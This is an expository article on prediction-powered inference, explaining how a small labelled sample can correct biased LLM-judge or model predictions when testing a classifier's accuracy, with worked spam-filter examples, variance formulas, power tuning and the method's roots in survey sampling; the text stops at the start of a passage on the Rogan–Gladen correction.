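# Prediction-powered tests of a classifier's accuracy, at a fixed sample size and under continuous monitoring

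## Why testing a classifier's accuracy needs labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for a message, or healthy or diseased for an X-ray. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, called labels, which usually come from people whose time is expensive. Inputs without labels are often nearly free. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a statistical method for this situation. A machine-learning model guesses the labels of a large unlabelled sample, and a small labelled sample is used to correct for the model's errors. The resulting confidence bounds are valid however bad the guesses are, and they are tighter when the guesses are good.

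### Accuracy as an average

Suppose an auditor wants to test a spam filter, the audited classifier. For each message, let Z, the filter's correctness, be 1 if the filter classifies the message correctly and 0 if it does not. The accuracy, θ, is the mean of Z over the population of messages that the filter will classify. The error rate, or risk, is 1 − θ.

*New Report* (2026), on evaluating AI systems, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who has graded every question in a benchmark still has to allow for chance in which questions were included, so the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Some pairs of language models that differ significantly on the benchmark do not differ significantly in the wider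 population. Below, accuracy means generalized accuracy.

Since the auditor cannot label the whole population, she draws n messages at random, pays for their labels, and reports the share that the filter got right. Another draw would have given a slightly different share. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error, and for a quantity that is always 0 or 1 it equals

√(θ(1 − θ)/n).

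Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same formula for language-model benchmarks, assuming that their questions are drawn at random from an unseen "super-population". If the filter's true accuracy is 90% and the auditor has 400 labels, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. An auditor who finds that 360 of the 400 messages were classified correctly would report an interval of 87.1% to 92.9%.

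Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. To reduce it to 0.75 points, the auditor needs 1,600 labels, which take 133 hours at five minutes each instead of 33. The formula also assumes independent draws, and it can understate the standard error when they are not independent. For DROP, a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 points from the formula and 1.34 after adjusting for the grouping.

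### The test and its power

Deploying a filter usually requires its accuracy to exceed a threshold, say 87%. The auditor's null hypothesis, the claim she hopes to refute, is that accuracy is at most 87%. The test is one-sided because only results above 87% count against that claim. She rejects the null if a filter with exactly 87% accuracy would rarely, by luck, score as high as the one she observed. She sets the cutoff for "rarely" in advance, commonly at 5%. This cutoff caps the type-I error, the chance of rejecting a true null, which here means approving a filter that falls short. With 400 labels, she rejects the null if the filter gets 360 or more correct. Equivalently, she approves the filter when a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is above 87%.

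Power is the chance of rejecting a false null. A filter with a true accuracy of 90% gets the 360 or more of 400 messages right that it needs to pass only about 55% of the time, so the power of this audit is about 55%. With 1,600 labels the power rises to about 98%, and roughly 720 would give 80%, a common target. Needing this many labels is a reason to look for a cheaper source of information.

### Guessed labels and their bias

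The auditor also has 40,000 unlabelled messages. A judge, meaning any model that supplies guesses in place of labels, can process all of them overnight. For each message, it outputs Ẑ, a prediction of whether the filter's decision is correct. The judge might be a large language model given the message and the filter's decision. Ẑ might also be the filter's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen category.

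The tempting shortcut is to treat the guesses as true labels and report their average over the pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this imputation, and warn that errors in the predictions will generally bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the size of the bias for a judge with yes-or-no verdicts. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the chance that it passes a correct decision, and q₀ its specificity, the chance that it fails a wrong one. The average verdict then tends to

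E[Ẑ] = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

which equals θ at every accuracy only if the judge is perfect.

Suppose the auditor's judge passes 98% of the filter's correct decisions and mistakenly passes 40% of its wrong ones. If the filter's true accuracy is 90%, the judge passes 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 92.2% of all its decisions. The table gives the interval the auditor would typically report from pools of different sizes if she took the judge's verdicts at face value.

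| Unlabelled messages | Average verdict | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92.2% | 1.34 points | 89.6% to 94.8% |
| 4,000 | 92.2% | 0.42 points | 91.4% to 93.0% |
| 40,000 | 92.2% | 0.13 points | 91.9% to 92.5% |
| 4,000,000 | 92.2% | 0.01 points | 92.17% to 92.23% |

The sampling error shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, but the bias stays at 2.2 points. Only the smallest pool gives an interval that contains the true accuracy, and only because that interval is wide. The bias does more harm to the test. This judge would mark a filter with 82% accuracy as correct on 87.6% of messages, and with 40,000 verdicts such a filter would clear the 87% bar about 19 times in 20. The type-I error rate is therefore around 95% instead of the nominal 5%.

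The auditor also cannot reuse a correction from an earlier classifier, because the bias depends on the accuracy she is trying to find. The judge above overstates accuracies below about 95% and understates those above it. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, Lee and colleagues put the crossover at 75%. They simulated that judge 10,000 times at each of 21 accuracies, with 1,000 test items. At all but a few of those accuracies, the interval computed from raw verdicts almost never contained the true value.

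Real judges can be much worse than the invented one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the language model Mistral Large grade the reasoning of another model, Gemma 3 12B, on law questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4%, but the judge's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 72.3%, with a 95% interval of 69.4% to 75.2%. On a labelled sample, the judge had approved about 72% of Gemma's wrong answers, which accounts for most of the gap. On biology questions, the same judge underestimated Gemma's accuracy (69.9% against a true 76.6%) and overestimated Qwen 2.5 7B's (82.6% against 71.8%), so the raw scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

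### Two worlds with the same inputs

A better judge would shrink the bias, but no method that uses only the pool can remove it entirely, as a simple construction shows.

Two worlds can have the same 40,000 messages, filter decisions, confidence scores and judge's verdicts, but different filter accuracy. In world A, the recipients agree with the filter on 36,000 messages, so its accuracy is 90%. In world B, the recipients regard unsolicited newsletters as spam, the filter lets newsletters through, and they agree with it on only 24,000, or 60%. Any procedure that uses only the messages and what a machine can compute from them therefore returns the same number in both worlds. If that number is 90%, it is 30 points wrong in world B. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 75%, which is 15 points wrong in both. A random sample of just 20 labels would distinguish the worlds with about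 a 5% chance of error either way, since the auditor would expect 18 correct decisions in world A and 12 in world B.

Labels from another population do not by themselves determine a classifier's accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes complete knowledge of a labelled source population and of how the inputs are distributed in a new one. It proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge determines the accuracy in the new population only if further assumptions single out the chance of each label given each input there. The paper's example uses overlapping bell curves, but the same problem arises with a spam filter. Suppose a filter flags every message that contains a link. Last year half of all messages were spam, 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail contained a link, and the filter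 was right 80% of the time. This year 84% of messages contain a link, up from 60%, and none are labelled, so these figures don't determine the filter's accuracy this year.

One explanation is label shift, in which spam has become more common but spam and legitimate mail each look as they did before. Spam must then make up 90% of messages, and the filter's accuracy has risen to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%. The other explanation is covariate shift, in which links have become more common but a message with a link is still 75% likely to be spam, and a message without one is still 87.5% likely to be legitimate. The filter's accuracy has then fallen to 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%. The unlabelled messages are equally consistent with both explanations, but the filter meets an 87% accuracy requirement only under the first.

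### What label-free estimators assume

There are methods that estimate accuracy without fresh labels, and some do well, but they all replace the missing information with an assumption. The most common assumption is calibration, which means that 80% of the predictions a classifier makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. If calibration holds on the new data, the classifier's average confidence there equals its accuracy. But whether it holds depends on the new labels, and the confidence scores can't be used to check it because they are the same in worlds A and B.

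Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. It starts from old labelled data on which the accuracy is known, say 90%, and finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. The estimate is the share of new examples above the same level. Individual confidence scores can be inaccurate, as long as the threshold that matched accuracy on the old data still matches it on the new data.

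It often does. With recalibrated scores, Garg and colleagues report an average error of 0.8 points on re-collected versions of the image benchmark ImageNet, and 2.9 points on similar variants of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. When the new images came from subpopulations absent from the training data (different kinds of thing within the same broad category), the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets, though ATC still outperformed the competing methods.

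In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested label-free estimators on 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks with unbalanced classes. ATC missed the true accuracy by 4.4 points on average, against 7.3 for temperature scaling, which rescales all confidence scores by a single constant. Setting a separate ATC threshold for each class cut the error to 3.5. But on a test set that contained only the two rarest classes, the existing methods missed by 27.0 points on average and the class-by-class versions by 21.7. Even an average error of four points exceeds the three-point margin between the auditor's 87% bar and her 90% filter, and she cannot tell from the pool whether the error in her case is smaller.

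Other methods of estimating accuracy without labels still need an assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses several classifiers on the same inputs and assumes that their errors are independent. For example, if three classifiers are better than chance and err equally often on both of two categories, their three pairwise rates of agreement give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as models with similar training data may, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the estimated accuracies are too high.

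The problem remains hard when recast as another task. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, shows that a perfect solution to any one of three tasks (calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating how frequent each class is in that data, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on it) can be used to solve the other two. In Moreo's experiments on estimating class frequencies, the methods that did best under covariate shift tended to be among the worst under label shift, and vice versa, with one notable exception. The user therefore has to know which kind of change has happened before choosing a method. If people's standards change, as between worlds A and B, even that choice doesn't help, because a model may remain confident in predictions that have become wrong, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026)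 notes.

These estimators can still serve as an early warning between audits, but they cannot support a test with a guaranteed type-I error, because the guarantee would depend on a condition that the auditor cannot check without labels. So she keeps her 400 random labels, and the 40,000 guesses can help the test only if the labels can correct them, for instance by measuring the judge's average error so that she can subtract it. The remaining questions are how much more powerful, if at all, guesses known to be biased can make a valid test, and whether the gain lasts if she runs the test more than once. The messages may change after deployment, and checking the results repeatedly as labels arrive inflates the type-I error of an ordinary test.

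## The prediction-powered estimate of accuracy

The auditor has the judge's verdict on every message and the right answer for 400 of them. On those 400 she can see how far the judge's average verdict lies from the filter's actual accuracy, and she can shift the average verdict on the pool by the same amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier. The prediction-powered estimate of accuracy is

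θ̂ = (mean of Ẑ over the N unlabelled examples) + (mean of Z − Ẑ over the n labelled examples).

The first term is the imputed estimate, and the second is the rectifier as measured on the labelled sample.

### Why the judge's errors cancel

Let μ be the average verdict that the judge would give over the whole population of messages. The unlabelled and labelled messages are both random samples of that population, so the first term has expected value μ and the second has expected value θ − μ. Their sum has expected value θ whatever μ is, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated audits.

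The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. If a judge passes every message, the first term is 1, the second is the labelled accuracy minus 1, and the estimate equals the labelled accuracy. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on every message, the standard error with 400 labels is 3 points, twice that of the labels alone. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations with 200 labels and 2,000 unlabelled points. With a crude step function as the predictor, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.9% of the time and were about 6% wider than intervals from the labels alone. With the best possible predictor, they contained it 95.0% of the time and were 61% narrower.

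### A worked audit

Suppose now that the judge passes 97% of the filter's right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. If the filter's true accuracy is 90%, the judge passes 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 89.3% of all decisions. Imputation from 40,000 verdicts would give an interval of about 89.0% to 89.6%, which misses the truth. A typical labelled sample looks like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
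|---|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 349 | 11 | 360 |
| Filter wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 357 | 43 | 400 |

The judge failed 11 right decisions and passed 8 wrong ones, so the rectifier is (11 − 8)/400, or 0.75 percentage points. The estimate is 89.3% + 0.75 points = 90.05%.

Rearranging the formula shows where the extra precision comes from:

θ̂ = (mean of Z on the labelled sample) + (mean of Ẑ on the pool − mean of Ẑ on the labelled sample).

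The second bracket uses the judge's verdicts to estimate how much easier or harder the labelled messages are than the pool. In about one audit in ten, the 400 labelled messages include 352 or fewer right decisions. With 352, an auditor who had only labels would report 88% and could not reject the null hypothesis, since her test needs 360. But the judge would typically pass only 351 of those 400 messages, or 87.75%, against 89.3% of the pool. This gap of 1.55 points is evidence that she drew unusually hard messages, and adding it to 88% raises the estimate to 89.55%.

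### Variance, interval and test

The two terms of the estimate come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Ẑ)/N + Var(Z − Ẑ)/n.

With yes-or-no verdicts, Z − Ẑ is 0 wherever the judge's verdict is correct, 1 where the judge fails a right decision and −1 where it passes a wrong one. Its variance is d − (θ − μ)², where d is the share of messages on which the judge errs. In the example d is 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.047, and the variance of Z − Ẑ is 0.0470, against 0.0900 for Z itself. The variance of Ẑ is 0.893 × 0.107 = 0.0956. The standard error is therefore

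√(0.0956/40,000 + 0.0470/400) = 0.0109,

compared with 0.0150 from the labels alone. Without a judge, the auditor would need about 750 labels to reach that precision. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample; the pool accounts for 2% of the variance.

The formula depends on the spread of the judge's errors, so a consistent bias in one direction adds little to the standard error. The earlier, more lenient judge's raw verdicts were 2.2 points too high, but with a rectifier it gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.0121, which is still smaller than the standard error from the labels alone.

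The auditor estimates the two variances from the sample. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent terms are approximately normal, so the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 estimated standard errors. For the sample in the table, this interval runs from 87.9% to 92.2%, compared with 87.1% to 92.9% from the labels alone.

For the one-sided test, she rejects the null hypothesis that accuracy is at most 87% if the lower bound, θ̂ − 1.645 standard errors, exceeds 87%. Here the bound is 88.2%, so the filter passes. It also passes on the unlucky sample with 352 right decisions, where the bound is 87.6%. If the filter's true accuracy is 90%, the power of the test rises from about 55% to about 85%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a p-value, the smallest error level at which the confidence interval excludes every value in the null. For the sample in the table, it is 0.006 with their two-sided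 interval and half that with the one-sided bound.

Auditors often pick the labelled messages from the pool itself. If the auditor removes them from the pool, the two samples stay independent and the formula still holds. If she leaves them in, the terms are correlated and the variance becomes Var(Z − Ẑ)/n + (Var(Z) − Var(Z − Ẑ))/N, but the standard error in the example is still 0.0109. If she cares only about those 40,000 messages and not about future ones, as with accuracy on a fixed benchmark, the average verdict on the pool is known, only the rectifier is uncertain, and the standard error is 0.0108. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, calls the practical differences between such formulas negligible when N is much larger than n, as it usually is.

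### What the guarantee requires

The proof never mentions the quality of the judge, but it leans heavily on how the auditor obtained her data.

Both samples have to come from the same population, or the μ in the first term and the μ in the second are different numbers and do not cancel. The judge has to be the same as well. Mozer points out that providers of language models often update them without notice, so that one version may score the labelled examples and a later version the pool. If the later version passed 30% of wrong decisions instead of 20%, the average verdict on the pool would rise to 90.3%, the rectifier would still add 0.7 points on average, and the estimate would settle at 91.0% however many labels the auditor bought. (If she knows how two populations differ, she can sometimes reweight the labelled examples to compensate.)

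An auditor comparing two classifiers can make a related mistake by computing a single rectifier from all the labels together. Mozer shows, for the analogous case of two arms of an experiment, that the shared rectifier cancels out of the difference and leaves the judge's full bias in place. On Fiedler's biology questions, where the judge ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order, a shared rectifier would move both scores by the same amount, and Gemma would still trail by 12.7 points instead of leading by 4.8. More labels would not correct this, because each classifier needs its own rectifier, measured on its own labelled answers.

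The auditor also has to choose the labelled messages at random. Suppose she labels only messages that the judge failed, because she thinks these are the ones worth checking. The filter was right on about 25% of them, so the average of Z − Ẑ is about 0.25, and the estimate is 89.3% + 25.2 points = 114.5%. Milder selection, such as labelling messages that users complained about, gives a wrong answer that looks plausible. She can give messages unequal chances of selection if she knows those chances and weights each label accordingly. Batches of near-identical messages from one sender still make the interval too narrow, as they do without a judge.

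The judge must also be fixed without using the labelled sample. If it had memorised the 400 labels, the rectifier and its estimated variance would both be zero. The auditor would then have only the imputation estimate, with an interval of 0.3 points either side and its bias uncorrected. Ordinary training on the labels has a weaker version of the same effect. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) explains that the fitted predictions then depend on which units were sampled, and that this dependence affects both the estimate and its estimated variance.

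In the simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, fitting the predictor on the same 200 labels used for the estimate cut the coverage of 95% intervals to 87.1%. With 400 labels, coverage was 93.6%. The estimates had almost no bias, so coverage fell because the standard errors were too small. Widening the intervals to account for the label reuse, without changing the estimates, raised coverage to 94.2% at 200 labels.

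An auditor can break this condition without training anything. If she tries ten prompts for a language-model judge and keeps the one that agrees best with her 400 labels, she has fitted the judge to those labels. She also breaks the condition if she includes some of the labelled messages in the prompt as examples and then counts them in the rectifier.

### Training the judge on the same labels

Sometimes no suitable judge exists, and the auditor has to train or adapt one with the labels she has. If she simply splits her 400 labels, using 200 for training and 200 for the rectifier, the standard error would be 0.0154 even if the trained judge were as good as the one in the example. That is slightly worse than using all 400 labels with no judge.

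Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this waste with a method they call cross-prediction. The auditor divides the labelled sample into K equal folds, typically ten, and trains ten judges, each on the 360 labels in nine of the folds. For the first term of the estimate, she averages the verdicts of all ten judges over the pool. For the rectifier, she scores each labelled message with the one judge that did not train on it. Each labelled message is then as new to its judge as the unlabelled messages are, so the errors cancel in expectation as before, and she can use all 400 labels for both training and the rectifier.

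The standard error is harder to derive because the ten judges share most of their training data, so the terms of the average are no longer independent. Zrnic and Candès prove a central limit theorem under a stability condition. As the labelled sample grows, each trained model's predictions must approach the average prediction of models trained on many independent datasets. Training must therefore give nearly the same model each time, though that model may be inaccurate. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that this condition is difficult to verify for complex models. To estimate the variance, they retrain on random subsets of the labels, 30 times in their experiments, and measure the errors on the points left out. Including the original ten, the auditor would train forty judges instead of one.

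Zrnic and Candès tested the method on satellite images, estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015 from 319, 638 or 957 labelled parcels of land. Its intervals were narrower than those from splitting the labels or from the labels alone, and they varied less from one random draw to the next. In the separate simulations with 200 labels, fitting on held-out folds gave 94.0% coverage, with intervals about half as wide as those from the labels alone. The coverage evidence is good, but the guarantee is weaker than for a judge fixed in advance because it depends on a property of the training procedure.

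### The general recipe and its finite-sample version

An auditor may want to know more than accuracy, for example the median cost of the filter's mistakes or how the odds of a right decision change with the length of a message. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover any quantity that minimises the average of a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. The mean of Z, for instance, is the θ that minimises the average of (Z − θ)²/2. At the bottom of the bowl the average slope is zero, so they test each candidate θ by checking whether the average slope there could be zero. For an overall error rate α, split into δ and α − δ, the steps are:

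1. From the pool, compute a confidence set for the average slope with predictions in place of true outcomes, allowing an error rate of α − δ.
2. From the labelled sample, compute a confidence set for the rectifier, here the average difference between the slope with true outcomes and the slope with predictions, allowing an error rate of δ.
3. Add the two sets, taking every sum of a member of one and a member of the other, and keep θ if the result contains zero.

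The chance that either set misses its target is at most δ + (α − δ) = α. When both sets contain their targets, the summed set contains the true average slope, which is zero at the correct θ, so the procedure keeps that θ.

For accuracy, the slope at θ is θ − Z with true outcomes and θ − Ẑ with verdicts. The difference, Ẑ − Z, is the earlier rectifier with its sign reversed. It does not depend on θ, so the recipe gives a single interval. If the auditor uses normal intervals and splits her 5% into 4.5% for the rectifier and 0.5% for the pool, the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.7%, about half a point wider on each side than the one she already had. For normal intervals, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the variances instead of splitting the 5%.

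The split is useful when the normal approximation is unsafe, which can happen with a very good judge. Suppose a judge passes every right decision and only 5% of wrong ones. It then errs on 0.5% of messages, always in the filter's favour, and there is a 13% chance that a sample of 400 labels contains none of its errors. When that happens, the estimated rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero. The auditor then reports an interval of about 0.3 points either side of an estimate that is typically 0.5 points too high, and the interval nearly always misses the truth. This raises the overall error rate from the nominal 5% to more than 12%.

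The finite-sample version uses confidence sets that hold at any sample size for quantities with known limits. The choice of set matters because Z − Ẑ can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of Z. With 400 labels, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the range, would give the rectifier a margin of 13.8 points. The labels alone would have a margin of 6.8 points, so using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

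Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use a construction by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to the variance. It rescales the data to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps running products for each candidate mean m. Each new observation x multiplies a product by 1 + b(x − m), where b, the bet, depends only on earlier observations. If m is the true mean, each factor averages 1, and the chance that a given product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method runs one product with positive bets and one with negative bets, and discards m if half the larger product reaches 1/α. The bets are larger when past observations have varied little, so the interval is narrow for a quantity such as Z − Ẑ that is zero on 95% of messages.

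### Where the estimator came from

The estimator for a mean is much older than 2023, and Angelopoulos and colleagues identify it as the difference estimator of survey sampling. A statistics office may have a register with a few facts about every resident but be able to interview only a sample. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman studied an estimator that predicts the answer of everyone on the register, sums the predictions, and adds the weighted prediction errors of the people in the sample. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the formula and notes that the estimator is unbiased regardless of the predictor's quality. If everyone has the same chance of an interview, dividing this estimate by the population size gives the formula for θ̂.

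Survey statisticians built a theory of "model-assisted" estimation on this idea during the 1980s. According to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), they treat the population's answers as fixed numbers and take all the randomness from the choice of sample, so their inference never assumes that the model is correct. Mozer argues that work on prediction-powered inference has not fully credited this theory. The complaint is fair for the later literature but less so for the 2023 paper. The neglect matters in practice because survey samplers had long ago worked out how to estimate separately within subgroups and how to choose which units to label on a fixed budget.

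Zhang, Brown and Cai (2016), in *Semi-supervised Inference*, derived a similar estimate without a prediction model. They had labelled examples with measured features and many more examples with features only. They fitted a least-squares line to the labelled examples, then adjusted the average outcome in the labelled sample by the slope times the difference between the average features of the labelled examples and those of all examples. In large samples, the resulting interval is shorter than the usual one whenever the features have some linear association with the outcome, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. The earliest version they know of, for surveys, is in a 1953 book by Cochran.

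Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) brought the idea to the evaluation of AI systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They estimated the average human rating of machine-written summaries and answers with the help of cheap automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference text. Their estimator subtracts a scaled and centred version of the automatic score from each human rating, which simulation researchers call a control variate. They proved that no unbiased estimator built from the same ratings and scores has a lower worst-case variance. They also proved that the scores do not help without a larger pool of scored examples, because estimating the average score from the labelled sample alone adds back all the noise that the scores remove.

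On about 10,000 human judgments, Chaganty and colleagues cut the cost of labelling by only 7% to 13%. One reason was that the scores were weak. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings was 0.31, whereas the judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.75 with the filter's correctness. The other reason was that the raters disagreed. On many tasks, ratings of the same text varied about as much as the quality of the texts did. They estimated that the savings would have been 30% to 41% with the same scores and noiseless raters, and 58% to 86% with a perfect score and the same raters. The running example assumes that every label is right, but an auditor whose labellers disagree about what counts as spam will gain less from any judge.

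In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly broadened the correction. They extended it from means to medians, regression coefficients and other minimisers of a loss, supplied the finite-sample guarantee, and covered certain differences between the labelled and unlabelled populations. They also treated the predictor as a model trained elsewhere, about which the statistician assumes nothing. This suits current practice, in which the judge is often a commercial language model whose inner workings the auditor cannot inspect. In their experiments, the number of labels needed to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms fell from 449 to 189. For a claim about median gene expression, it fell only from 900 to 764. They also tested an earlier correction by Wang, McCormick and Leek, which fits a model of the true outcomes given the predicted ones, and found that the earlier correction's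 intervals were biased and missed the true value too often.

Survey statisticians had one more refinement, the generalised regression estimator, which multiplies the predictions by a fitted coefficient before using them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the same thing to prediction-powered inference as a weight, λ:

θ̂(λ) = (mean of Z on the labelled sample) + λ × (mean of Ẑ on the pool − mean of Ẑ on the labelled sample).

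With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The bracket has expected value zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and the auditor can choose λ just to make the variance small.

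## How much the predictions help, and when they hurt

The variance of the weighted estimate has two sources. The labelled sample contributes Var(Z − λẐ)/n, and the pool contributes λ²Var(Ẑ)/N. With r = n/N, they add up to

Var(θ̂(λ)) = [Var(Z) − 2λ Cov(Z, Ẑ) + λ²(1 + r) Var(Ẑ)]/n.

Var(Z)/n is the variance from the labels alone. Cov(Z, Ẑ) is positive when the judge passes right decisions more often than wrong ones, so the term in λ is the gain from the predictions. The term in λ² is the noise they add.

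### The best weight

The gain grows in proportion to λ and the noise in proportion to its square. A small weight on an informative judge therefore always helps, and a large enough weight always hurts. The variance is lowest at

λ* = Cov(Z, Ẑ)/((1 + r) Var(Ẑ)),

where it equals

(Var(Z)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + r)).

Here ρ is the correlation between Z and Ẑ, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because ρ² is never negative, using the best weight never does worse than using the labels alone. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing λ by this formula "power tuning".

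*Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) points out that λ* is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts Z from Ẑ, divided by 1 + r. With yes-or-no verdicts, the slope is the filter's accuracy on the messages the judge passes minus its accuracy on those the judge fails. In the running example these accuracies are 97.8% and 25.2%, so the slope is 0.725 and λ* = 0.725/1.01 = 0.72. A weight of 1 would be right only if the filter were right on every message the judge passes and wrong on every message the judge fails.

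The factor 1 + r accounts for the noise in the pool's average. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron) uses the plain slope instead, which leaves a fraction 1 − (1 − r)ρ² of the variance. With 100 unlabelled messages for every labelled one, the two weights give almost identical results. If the pool were the same size as the labelled sample, the plain slope would not reduce the variance, while λ* would still reduce it by a fraction ρ²/2.

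### What tuning does for the audit

The effective sample size is the number of labels that would give the same precision without predictions:

n/(1 − ρ²/(1 + r)).

For the judge that passes 97% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.97 − 0.20) = 0.0693, and ρ² is 0.0693²/(0.0900 × 0.0956) = 0.56. The remaining share of the variance is 0.447, so the auditor's 400 labels give the same precision as 895 labels would without the judge.

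The table compares this judge with a weak one that passes 90% of right decisions and 50% of wrong ones. Power is again calculated for a threshold of 87% and a true accuracy of 90%, but here with the normal approximation throughout, which gives somewhat higher power than the calculations behind the earlier 55% and 85%.

| Estimate | λ | Standard error | Effective sample size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
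| 400 labels alone | 0 | 1.50 points | 400 | 64% |
| Running judge, full weight | 1 | 1.09 points | 751 | 86% |
| Running judge, tuned | 0.72 | 1.00 points | 895 | 91% |
| Weak judge, full weight | 1 | 1.87 points | 258 | 48% |
| Weak judge, tuned | 0.30 | 1.41 points | 454 | 69% |

At full weight, the weak judge costs the auditor more than a third of her labels. After tuning, it adds the equivalent of 54.

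The effective sample size rises slowly with the correlation at first, then very fast. With 400 labels and 40,000 unlabelled messages, it is 532 at a correlation of 0.5, 777 at 0.7, and 2,020 at 0.9. With a perfect judge it would be 40,400, as if the auditor had labelled the whole pool as well. Auditors with very good judges therefore get most of the benefit, and improving a judge from mediocre to fair adds little.

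A judge's usefulness also depends on the classifier it is judging. Suppose the filter improves to 99% accuracy while the judge still passes 97% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones. Most of the messages the judge fails are now ones the filter got right, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. The squared correlation drops from 0.56 to 0.16, and the effective sample size drops from 895 to 476. An auditor who kept λ = 1 after the filter improved would do far worse than with no judge, because her 400 labels would give only as much precision as about 127 labels used alone.

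### When full weight does harm

The variance is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at λ*. At λ = 0 it equals the variance from the labels alone, and by symmetry it returns to that value at 2λ*. Full weight (λ = 1) therefore helps only if λ* is above one half. With a large pool, this means the filter's accuracy must differ by more than 50 points between the messages the judge passes and those it fails. For the weak judge the difference is 30 points, so full weight increases the variance.

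In an appendix to *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos and colleagues express the same condition as a limit on the judge's error rate, assuming the judge errs equally often on outcomes of 0 and 1. If half the outcomes are 1, the judge must err on fewer than 25% of cases for λ = 1 to help. If 10% or 90% of them are 1, it must err on fewer than about 9.5%. So when the filter being tested is 90% accurate, a judge used at full weight must be wrong slightly less often than the filter is.

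They also give two real cases where the predictions hurt. For the Amazon deforestation data, they replaced their tree-based predictor with a linear regression, and rejecting the null hypothesis took 40 labels with predictions and 35 without. In a study of protein structure, they cut the pool to 1,000 proteins, and the method needed 869 labels, compared with 652 for the classical test. The protein predictions were as good as before, but the average over so small a pool was too noisy.

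Tuning the weight is meant to remove both problems. In the simulations in *PPI++*, the outcomes have variance 1 and each prediction is the outcome plus random noise. When the noise also has variance 1, ρ² is 0.5. Full weight then gains nothing, because Z − Ẑ varies as much as Z does. A weight of one half cuts the variance in half. When the noise has variance 4, full weight gives four times the variance of ignoring the predictions, while the best weight gives a fifth less. With a pool of 10,000, the tuned intervals were essentially never wider than those from ignoring the predictions or giving them full weight.

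Some other ways of using a judge have no such safeguard. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, takes the earlier formula for the average verdict of a judge with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, and solves it for θ:

θ = (E[Ẑ] + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

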